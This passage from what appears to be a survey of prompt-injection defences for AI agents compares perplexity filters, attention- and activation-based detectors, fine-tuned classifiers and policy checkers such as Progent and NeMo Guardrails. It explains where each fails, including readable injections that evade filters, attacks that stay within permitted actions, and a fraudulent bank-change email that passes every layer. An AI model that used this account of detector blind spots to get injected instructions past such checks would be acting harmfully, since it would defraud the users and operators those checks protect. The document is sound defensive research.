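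Researchers introduced perplexity filters to stop attacks that a program writes by trial and error. These attacks often end in a string of gibberish that makes the model more likely to comply. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A short string may barely raise the average perplexity of a long prompt, so *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also tested a filter that scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

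Such a filter has nothing to detect in attacks written in fluent English. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them collected from public sources such as forums and code repositories, through a windowed filter, and it detected none. They report zero detections in 3,000 records, but those records count the same 100 prompts once for each combination of six models and five thresholds.

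*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for emails that an agent retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. It can also raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which have high perplexity. These false alarms could be a serious nuisance for an agent that reads invoices full of reference numbers and links.

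### Reading the agent's own model

An encoder or a perplexity filter examines a text from outside the agent. Other detectors measure what happens inside the agent's language model when it processes the text.

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when a model computes the next one. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights. Hung and colleagues found that in some heads, attention shifts from the original instruction towards an injected one, which they call the distraction effect.

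To find those heads, they took 30 random sentences and added a simple override to a copy of each. They kept the heads that gave the original instruction much less attention in the copies, with a gap of at least four standard deviations on each side. In Llama 3 8B, this left 0.3% of the heads. The focus score is the average attention that these heads give to the instruction, measured at the last token of the input, and a low score indicates an injection. On two collections of short prompts, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models tested.

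Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tried the method on AgentDojo in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, and the average AUROC fell to 0.57, close to guessing. They used only 51 samples, so the exact figure is uncertain. The likely reason for the drop is that AgentDojo's tool results are long and structured. In the one model they examined closely, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction when an injection was present, and Attention Tracker discards such heads.

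Kawasaki and Lee's version uses every attention head and weights each one by how well it separates the two classes. It reached 0.94 when trained on samples from AgentDojo, but only 0.62 when trained on the simple sentences. Hung and colleagues get the focus score from a computation the model already performs, but storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Kawasaki and Lee expect that a better implementation could reduce the memory use.

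TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) describe in *Get my drift?*, reads activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between a model's layers. It records the activations at the last token twice, once when the model has read only the user's task and again when it has also read the outside document. It then subtracts one from the other:

Δ = activations(task and document) − activations(task alone)

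TaskTracker uses a logistic regression classifier to decide from Δ whether the document has introduced a new task. Its baseline, unlike the clean counterpart in Sekar and colleagues' method, is always available because the system has the user's request before it fetches anything.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary questions and tasks inserted into encyclopedia paragraphs, and tested it on jailbreaks and malicious requests. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On a harder private collection that included long documents, code and tool use, the AUROC was 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

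The signal appears to depend on whether the model takes a passage as an instruction. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked a model to summarise harmless chat logs, which are full of requests, the logs produced a large shift in its activations. The shift dropped to the level of clean text when they firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the logs. They say it is still unclear what the activations capture, and the signal may be partly structural.

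Both methods need access that many companies don't have. Attention Tracker needs the model's attention weights and TaskTracker needs its activations, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet normally gets only the generated text. The model's developer could run either check, as could anyone who hosts an open-weight model. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running TaskTracker on a second, smaller model as a stand-in, but they did not test this. The stand-in might also react differently from the model that controls the tools.

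TaskTracker also treats every instruction in a document as a violation, including harmless ones. That rule suits summarising web pages, but it suits the tasks in AgentDyn poorly because the agent has to follow some instructions from outsiders. TaskTracker could also miss the supplier's email if it contains no instruction and only states that the account number has changed. The agent could then pay the wrong account while carrying out the user's original request to pay the bill.

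## How do text detectors perform on data they were not trained on?

Most downloadable injection detectors are fine-tuned classifiers. Their developers take a small language model and train all of it on texts labelled harmless or malicious, instead of adding a classifier to fixed embeddings. The trained model scores each new text between 0 and 1 and, by default, flags those above 0.5.

Like Reflex-Guard, a fine-tuned classifier may score well partly by learning to tell datasets apart. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect in classifiers that read a language model's activations, as TaskTracker does. When the training and test texts came from the same 18 datasets, the AUROC was 0.996 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Fomin tested on each dataset after training on the other 17, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

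Results on individual datasets were erratic. On InjecAgent, a collection of attacks planted in tool results, the classifier caught 98.9% of attacks when it used Llama's activations and none when it used a small Qwen model's. A separate classifier identified the dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, so the datasets are easy to tell apart.

### PIGuard and NotInject

A classifier may also learn to flag words such as "ignore" wherever they appear, because they are common in attacks. It could then flag a supplier's genuine request to ignore its old bank details.

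In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject to test for this problem and trained a detector to avoid it. The final version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave the detector the name most researchers now use.

NotInject consists of 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words, so any flag is a false alarm. Li and Liu first listed words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless texts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then narrowed the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 prompts with one of these words each, 113 with two and 113 with three. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts, and a widely used detector from ProtectAI flagged 43%.

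PIGuard's training aims to remove this bias without using NotInject. After a first round of training, Li and Liu gave the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while detection of attacks rose from 76% to 77%.

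This method is clever, but NotInject is a favourable test of it because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the test prompts, apparently from the same instructions and with the same combinations of one, two or three words.

Shire and Kim (2026) tested a similar remedy in *PIDS-Bench* by adding harmless texts with attack-like features to the training data of two classifiers. False alarms almost disappeared on test prompts they had curated themselves, but stayed high on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test data and still flagged about a third of the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to be difficult, so the false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use.

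### Fifteen detectors on tool results

A detector inside an agent mostly reads tool results, such as database records, lists and short confirmations. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (October 2026) examined whether scores on public benchmarks predict how a detector handles this material. The study covers 15 downloadable detectors, including PIGuard, several from ProtectAI and Meta, and newer ones built for agents. Liu also used two general language models as judges, giving them the user's request along with the tool result.

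*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, one of the three benchmarks, to measure whether language models follow injected instructions. BIPIA places 250 malicious instructions in material such as emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Half of the instructions are for training defences and half for testing them. Liu turned BIPIA into a test of detectors by checking whether they could tell the altered material from the original.

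The other two were AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attacks, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean one. An earlier attempt labelled results by searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages, so every result that carried one common attack was labelled harmless. This would have made the detectors' false positive rates look higher than they were.

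In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the update, and PIGuard flags that message with a score of 1.00. A system that drops flagged results would fail the task even though there was no attack.

At the default threshold, PIGuard and the second version of ProtectAI's detector each flagged 20% of the harmless results in the AgentDojo test that included attacks. They flagged about 30% of a complete set of clean results. Of the 97 tasks with no attack present, PIGuard would have stopped 60% and ProtectAI's detector 69%.

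The 20% figure is lower because it leaves out the results that an attacker could write in, such as a calendar event with a description. Liu's counts imply that PIGuard flagged about 42% of those results when they were clean, compared with 73% when they contained an attack. Many of the attacks it caught were therefore in records that it might have flagged anyway. The records' format caused some of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before.

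To compare detection rates, Liu set each detector's threshold separately for each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items. The table gives results for seven of the detectors. Its second column uses the default threshold and the complete set of clean results.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
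|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The ranking by false positive rate was more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. An operator can learn something about a detector's false alarms from another agent's data, but much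 less about the attacks it will catch.

The individual AgentDojo detection rates are imprecise. That test has only 195 distinct harmless results, so one or two high-scoring ones determine where the 1% threshold falls. For example, the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B had a detection rate of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 75%.

### Overlap with the training data

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because it had been trained on similar material. Liu searched its published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks from the test half were there, so PIGuard hadn't memorised the attacks it was catching. But the two halves have the same authors, and their attacks appear in the same kinds of email and table. Training on one half and testing on the other is standard practice, but it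 doesn't show how a detector will do on unfamiliar material.

The same training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, this time as short prompts. Liu had used all 62 in the τ-bench test, where they appeared inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results that carried an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine. The difference means little with so few attacks in the second group, but there is no sign that having seen the wording helped.

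Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The results for Horizon-Labs fit this well. Its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. However, Liu could search only for exact copies, and only PIGuard's and Horizon-Labs's developers published enough data to search. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, but it caught only 20% of AgentDojo attacks, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught 69%. Liu's explanation is convincing for PIGuard, but an operator can't assume that a detector trained on agent data will work on a particular agent.

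Detection rates also depended on the purpose of the injected instruction. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The two judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent benchmarks but at most 15% of those in BIPIA. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks, and didn't test other wordings of the question.

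All of these tests were static. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker who adapted to a detector would get more attacks past it.

### Detection under a strict limit

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda trained their own detectors and measured how many attacks each caught when allowed to flag only 1%, 5% or 10% of harmless prompts. The training set had 694 prompts from three public collections of jailbreaks, injections and harmless requests. They trained each detector three times on different random splits of the data and averaged the results.

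They compared four basic kinds of detector: one that counts words and word pairs, one that applies logistic regression to fixed embeddings, and two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They also added hand-written rules for signs such as fake system messages, which helped in some tests and hurt in others.

The evaluation used familiar data and three unfamiliar test sets. The first combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The second combines injections with the harmless prompts from NotInject. The third is a larger collection of injections and harmless prompts from the company Qualifire. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

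| Detector | Familiar data | Harmful requests | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28% | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| Fixed embeddings | 51% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| RoBERTa | 55% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| DeBERTa | 74% | 34% | 35% | 10% |

Every detector did worse on all three unfamiliar sets, and none did well on Qualifire. The study also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses ProtectAI's detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 33% of the Qualifire attacks, more than the study's own detectors did, but only 0.3% of the attacks in the set that included NotInject. It must have given some of NotInject's harmless prompts higher scores than almost all of the attacks.

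Average measures hide much of this. The embedding detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on Qualifire but caught only 6% of attacks. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would flag a large share of harmless prompts. On the set with NotInject, the word counter had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts), with 0.81 to DeBERTa's 0.73. But DeBERTa caught more attacks at the 1% limit.

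These figures are rough. The familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit on false alarms allowed none. DeBERTa's 35% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The training set was also small, at 694 prompts, so detectors trained on more data could well do better.

### When attacks are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as harmless texts, but an agent will usually read far more harmless texts than attacks. Suppose its tools return 10,000 results, of which 10 contain an injection, and a detector catches 9 of the 10. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 harmless results, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If the rate is 20%, as it was for PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector in Liu's mixed test, it flags about 2,000 harmless results, and under 0.5% of its alarms are real.

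In general, if a share a of the results contain an injection, the detector catches a share d of those, and its false positive rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)

This is hard to see from accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the two detectors in the example would be 94.5% and 85% accurate, even though the second raises twenty times as many false alarms as the first. On the 10,000 tool results, the better detector would be 99% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

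The assumed rate of one injection per thousand results may also be too high. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks far less often than that in their search of GitHub, and at rates that low, almost every alarm from any of these detectors would be false.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can raise a detector's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptShield* that this can be a poor tradeoff. At the default threshold, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the injections in their benchmark and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false positive rate to about 1%, but detection fell to 12.8%.

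Their own detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did far better. The table applies that detector's measured rates to the example of 10,000 results, 10 of which contain injections.

| False positive rate | Injections caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 8.8 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 4.8 | 5 | 49% |

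This detector has to miss about half of the attacks for about half of its alarms to be real. That result is optimistic for an agent, because the benchmark leaves out tool calls. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds using the test data, which they say in retrospect was a mistake.

An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, and a good value for one detector may be useless for another. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The documentation for *PIGuard onnx*, a third-party repackaging of PIGuard, recommends blocking at 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. The higher threshold may help with many texts, but it would still block the password confirmation, which scored 1.00.

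If a person reviews each alarm for one minute, they spend about 33 hours on 2,000 false alarms to find nine real attacks. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99.5% of the time. If the stack blocks flagged results automatically, some tasks fail for no reason that users can see. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use.

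Operators therefore have good reasons to raise the threshold, run the detector on fewer inputs or stop reading its alarms. Each of these changes lets more attacks through than the published detection rate suggests. A benchmark counts a correct alarm as a caught attack, even if a tired reviewer would have dismissed it.

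## What does a policy compliance checker establish about an action?

A policy compliance checker tests the payment that the agent proposes, not the supplier's email. This is much easier because a payment tool takes only a few arguments, such as a payee, an account number and an amount, while a request for money can be worded in many different ways.

NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* recommends treating all model output as untrusted. Any service the model calls should check that the user is authorized to make that call, validate the arguments, and refuse any action that isn't on a list of permitted ones. A developer can follow this advice without being able to detect injections.

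### A policy as a list of tests

A policy is a set of yes-or-no tests on a tool call c and the current state s, which includes facts such as how much the agent has already paid out today. The checker permits the call only if every test passes:

permit(c, s) = t₁(c, s) and t₂(c, s) and … and tₖ(c, s)

The state can also record taint, meaning that the agent has read untrusted material during the session. The checker in *LivePI* uses taint, the tool's name and arguments, the call's estimated cost and any detector results. Its rules then allow the call, block it or hold it for review.

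An accounts assistant might have this policy:

| Tool | Tests that must all pass |
|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | The supplier is on the approved list. The account number matches the list. The payment is at most £5,000. The day's payments, including this one, come to at most £20,000. |
| Send an email | Every recipient is a colleague or an approved supplier's address on file. |
| Read a file | The file is in the accounts folder. |
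| Anything else | None; the checker always blocks the call. |

Suppose the fraudulent email leads the agent to propose a payment of £3,000 to the supplier's supposed new bank account. The checker blocks the payment because the account number doesn't match the list. It would also block a payment of £50,000 to a genuine supplier, an email sending the supplier list to a stranger, and any attempt by the agent to edit the list.

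A policy written in code returns the same result for a given call whether the model that issued it is well-behaved or compromised. This holds even for the fully compromised model in the threat model of *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which follows every injected instruction and works through a library of attacks.

The protection depends on parts of the system outside the model. The same paper has to assume that the policy, the monitor that enforces it, the tools and the channel for human approval are all intact. If an attacker can change the supplier list, the checker will approve payments to the attacker.

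### Rules in code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule's trigger is any bank transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and its response is to ask the user for confirmation.

The conditions in an AgentSpec rule describe a bad case, and the rule's response follows only if all of them are true. An action that no rule describes therefore goes ahead, whereas the accounts policy blocks anything it doesn't list. Describing bad cases interferes less with ordinary work, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

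Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the language on a coding agent, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories and one hand-written rule per category. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The paper reports that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs. That figure appears to leave out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

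Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds in runs that averaged 25 seconds. The risky requests came directly from the user, and the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks. The test is good evidence that rules can stop known kinds of dangerous code with little delay, but it provides little evidence about injection.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, blocks any call that no rule allows. Its policies are lists of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. If a call matches both an "allow" rule and a "forbid" rule, Progent blocks it. No language model takes part in this decision. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error that explains why, so that the agent can continue the task another way.

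A single policy for all tasks tends to be too loose or too strict. Sending an email is necessary if the user says "email Alice an update", but suspicious if the user only wants a summary of unread messages. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model can revise the policy as the agent learns more.

Revisions are risky because they draw on tool results, which an attacker may have written. Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver checks whether

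A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy revision takes effect automatically unless it would allow at least one new call, in which case it needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs a new permission to use Slack. One of those emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would need another new permission. The solver correctly identifies both changes as expansions of the agent's permissions. It can't establish that the user would want only the first, so whoever approves the changes must decide.

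Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark for agents, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues set the system to accept every policy expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing in these runs, and the results depended on how well the model wrote the policies. When the first policy was kept fixed, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

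### Written policies that a model interprets

Code can compare account numbers, but it can't easily test whether a refusal is polite. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers use a language model for checks such as politeness. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a proxy between the user and the main model. Developers write rules, or rails, in a language called Colang, and a rail can run ordinary code or call a model. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, rails can now act on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and the final output.

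NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* documents the simplest way to enforce a written policy. The developer puts the policy in a prompt, the software adds the chatbot's message, and a model answers yes or no on whether to block it. A sample policy prohibits offensive language and requires polite refusals, but permits instructions to employees on protecting the company's interests. These rules would be hard to write as code, but a capable model should apply them sensibly in most cases.

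But the model's answer is a prediction and can be wrong. According to the documentation, performance is "strongly dependent" on the model's ability to follow the prompt. The same injection might also mislead both the agent and the reviewing model.

In the 2023 tests, moderating both input and output raised GPT-3.5's block rate for harmful requests from 93% to nearly 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. Rebedea and colleagues still advise against using the toolkit as the only protection, especially for safety.

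*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) applies NeMo Guardrails to an agent that reads security alerts and can block an internet address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing. One guardrail uses a model to screen each alert for injections, and another uses it to check that the agent's answer is well formed and names one of the four approved actions. The guardrails stopped 18 of 20 injections. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

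One of the two misses was an attempt at unauthorised tool use. A line of code can check without error whether an action is on a list of four, so it makes little sense to use a model for that. A model is more useful for judgments that code can't make.

NeMo Guardrails now includes some fixed checks of this kind. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes an optional, experimental engine that blocks a call unless it names a declared tool and its arguments fit the declared format. These checks don't use a model. In their basic form, they would allow a payment to a fraudster, because the fraudster's account number has the correct format. To block it, the developer would have to add a list of approved accounts.

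Some researchers are trying to turn written policies into code automatically. *NOMOS* (2026), for example, compiles them into checks on tool calls and verifies the checks before the agent runs.

### Rules for a chatbot's answers

A chatbot that only answers questions makes no payments, so its policy has to cover what it writes. The last layer of the chatbot defence by Ahmed and colleagues is a set of yes-or-no rules about each answer, several of which depend on learned scores. It blocks an answer that meets any of these conditions:

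- The answer is too similar to the system prompt, which suggests a leak.
- It contains a name or phrase typical of a successful jailbreak or injection.
- Llama Guard 2, a classifier that detects harmful content, gives it a score of at least 0.5.

The layer also refers an answer to a person if the input checks flagged the user's message, or if the answer's embedding is too far from that of a sample answer in the chatbot's normal style.

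The leak test compares the embeddings of the answer and the system prompt, and blocks the answer if their cosine similarity is 0.85 or more. This should catch a copy or close paraphrase of the whole prompt, but an answer that reveals one confidential sentence from a long prompt could easily score below 0.85.

The output layer alone cut the attack success rate to 38.6%, a little over half the undefended rate. Each of the other layers alone reduced it less. The rate was 35.1% with NeMo Guardrails on its default settings and 11.3% with the full defence.

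The tests probably favour the output layer, because Ahmed and colleagues scored the attacks by nearly the same criteria that the layer uses. They counted a leak as successful if its similarity to the system prompt was at least 0.85, and a harmful answer as successful if Llama Guard 2 classified it as unsafe. A leak that scored 0.80 would therefore get past the defence and still count as a failed attack. Human ratings of 100 answers agreed closely with the automatic scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but a sample that small may contain few borderline leaks.

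The full defence's false positive rate of 4.8% also looks too low, because the second and third layers alone had a rate of 7.4%. Ahmed and colleagues count a harmless query as a false positive if any layer blocks or alters it, so adding a layer can't reduce the rate, and the full defence should flag at least 7.4% of harmless queries. They attribute the lower rate to the second layer removing injections before they reach the third, but harmless queries contain no injections.

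### Permission and purpose

When a payment passes the accounts policy, the company knows that the payee is on its list and that the amount is within its limits. It doesn't know whether the user wanted the payment. The two can come apart in both directions:

| Proposed payment | Permitted? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| £3,000 to an approved account for a genuine invoice | Yes | Yes |
| £3,000 to the account in a fraudulent email | No | No |
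| £3,000 to a supplier's genuine new account | No | Yes |
| £4,000 to an approved supplier for work it never did | Yes | No |

The last row shows a semantically valid attack. An injected instruction could lead the agent to make that payment, and it would pass every test. The email rule has the same weakness, because it would let the agent send one supplier's confidential prices to another approved supplier.

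Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the user's task needs. They give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into preferring the attacker's product to other valid options. The security agent has a similar problem. Deleting a file is one of its four approved actions, so a check on the action's name would allow it to delete an important file as well as a malicious one.

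*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* sets a stricter standard. It treats the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent, and counts an attack as successful if any call with side effects differs from what that request authorises. Researchers can score a benchmark this way because they know the correct calls for each task. A deployed checker has only the request. A request such as "pay this week's invoices" doesn't specify payees or amounts, so the agent has to get them from documents that an attacker may have written. Some systems write a policy from the purpose of each task, and others, such as CaMeL and FIDES, track which data came from untrusted sources.

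Even so, a policy that ignores purpose can limit the damage. Under the accounts policy, a completely compromised agent can pay out at most £20,000 a day, and only to approved suppliers, from whom the company has a reasonable chance of recovering the money. A text detector that catches 99% of attacks sets no such limit, because any attack it misses could empty the account.

### The cost of better rules

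Defenders can add a better rule to close a known gap, but the rule still depends on the accuracy of the data it uses. For example, if a policy allows payments only to approved bank accounts, a supplier's genuine new account will fail until someone updates the approved list. If a clerk copies the new number from an email, a fraudster's account can get onto the list, and the next payment to it will pass every test.

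The company can prevent this by requiring the clerk to confirm each change by phone, using the number already on file. This works because the answer comes from a source that the email's author doesn't control. The calls also take little time. If a company has 400 suppliers and a tenth of them change banks each year, 15-minute calls would add up to ten hours of work a year. Preventing one fraudulent payment of £5,000 would easily justify that.

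Other gaps are harder to close. To stop payments for work that nobody did, the checker could require each invoice to match a purchase order and a record of delivery. That suits a factory that buys steel every month, but electricity bills and emergency repairs often have no purchase order. The company would need exceptions for them, and an attacker could try to make a false invoice fit one.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, which are still error-prone to write by hand. It also warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to relax a policy. The solver's check protects well against this only if whoever approves policy expansions is careful.

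Language models can write rules with less human effort, but the rules vary in quality. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of their risky coding requests, and the rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. For a household robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. People can also write rules that are too narrow or too broad.

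Rules also need maintenance because suppliers, staff and tools change. An outdated list blocks genuine payments, and staff may then start approving exceptions without checking them. Small mistakes can also be hard to notice. In NeMo Guardrails, a misspelled name in the settings can switch off the new checks on tool calls, with only a warning in the log unless the developer has chosen a stricter setting.

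A policy checker is easiest to justify when the permitted actions form a short, stable list and mistakes are expensive, as with payments to suppliers. It is much harder to justify for a sales assistant that writes to new customers every day. A list of approved recipients would block much of the assistant's work, and a rule loose enough to let it write to any customer would also let it write to an attacker.

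## Why can a plausible instruction pass all three layers?

The accounts policy works only if someone keeps the approved list of bank accounts up to date. Suppose the company gives that job to the agent, which already reads the suppliers' emails. The policy now lets the agent change a supplier's bank details if the supplier is on the list and the new account number is valid.

A fraudulent notice can then get through all three layers as a short, polite email that names the supplier, gives the new details and asks the company to use them from the next payment. The syntactic filter finds no listed phrase, hidden text or encoding. The embedding-space detector places the email among genuine notices because the subject and wording are nearly the same. A fine-tuned classifier can't distinguish it either, because whatever it has learned about genuine notices also applies to this one. The agent proposes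 to update the supplier's record, and the policy compliance checker allows it. When the next invoice arrives, the account number now matches the list, and the agent pays it.

All three checks have worked correctly. The email is well formed and typical of supplier mail, and the agent has permission to make the change. But all of this would be true whoever owned the account. The company could take the permission away, but then a clerk would have to decide what to do with the same email.

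### The lowest possible error

Suppose 1,000 notices arrive with the same wording, and 5 of them are fraudulent. The account numbers differ, but a number alone doesn't reveal who owns the account. A check that uses only the text can't tell the fraudulent notices from the genuine ones, so it can either pass them all and miss the 5 frauds or stop them all and block 995 genuine notices. Stopping a random tenth doesn't help, because it would catch half a fraud on average and block about 100 genuine notices.

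More generally, let p(x) be the probability that a message with text x is an attack. A check that passes x is wrong with probability p(x), and one that stops x is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). The lowest possible error for that text is therefore

min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

For the supplier notices, the minimum error rate is 0.005, and the check achieves it by passing every notice, including all five frauds. The average of this minimum over all texts is called the Bayes error, and no detector that uses only the text can do better, regardless of its size or how much training data it has.

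The two errors rarely cost the same. If each fraud costs £5,000, the five cost £25,000, so stopping all the notices is cheaper as long as each delay to a genuine one costs less than about £25. That may well be a sensible rule for a company, but it treats every change of bank details as suspect instead of detecting which ones are attacks.

Information from outside the text can lower the minimum. Suppose the check also verifies that each email came from the supplier's own mail system. In this invented example, 993 genuine notices pass verification and 2 fail because an employee used a personal account. Four of the frauds fail, but one passes because the attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The company could also phone each supplier at the number in its records.

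| Information used | Best decision | Frauds passed | Genuine notices stopped | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Pass everything | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Text and sender verification | Stop unverified notices | 1 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Text and a call to the supplier | Stop notices the supplier denies | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last row assumes that the supplier always answers, and answers correctly. With extra evidence e, the relevant probability becomes p(x, e) instead of p(x). Extra evidence can't raise the lowest possible error, since the check doesn't have to use it. But it lowers the error only if it changes the decision on some messages.

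Sender verification does not detect the fraud sent from the supplier's own mailbox. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues more generally that trusting a source neither guarantees that its content is harmless nor authorises every instruction in it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a related result that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. They consider two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is harmful. If the agent acts with probability q in one situation, it must also act with probability q in the other, so

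P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses the legitimate request) = q + (1 − q) = 1

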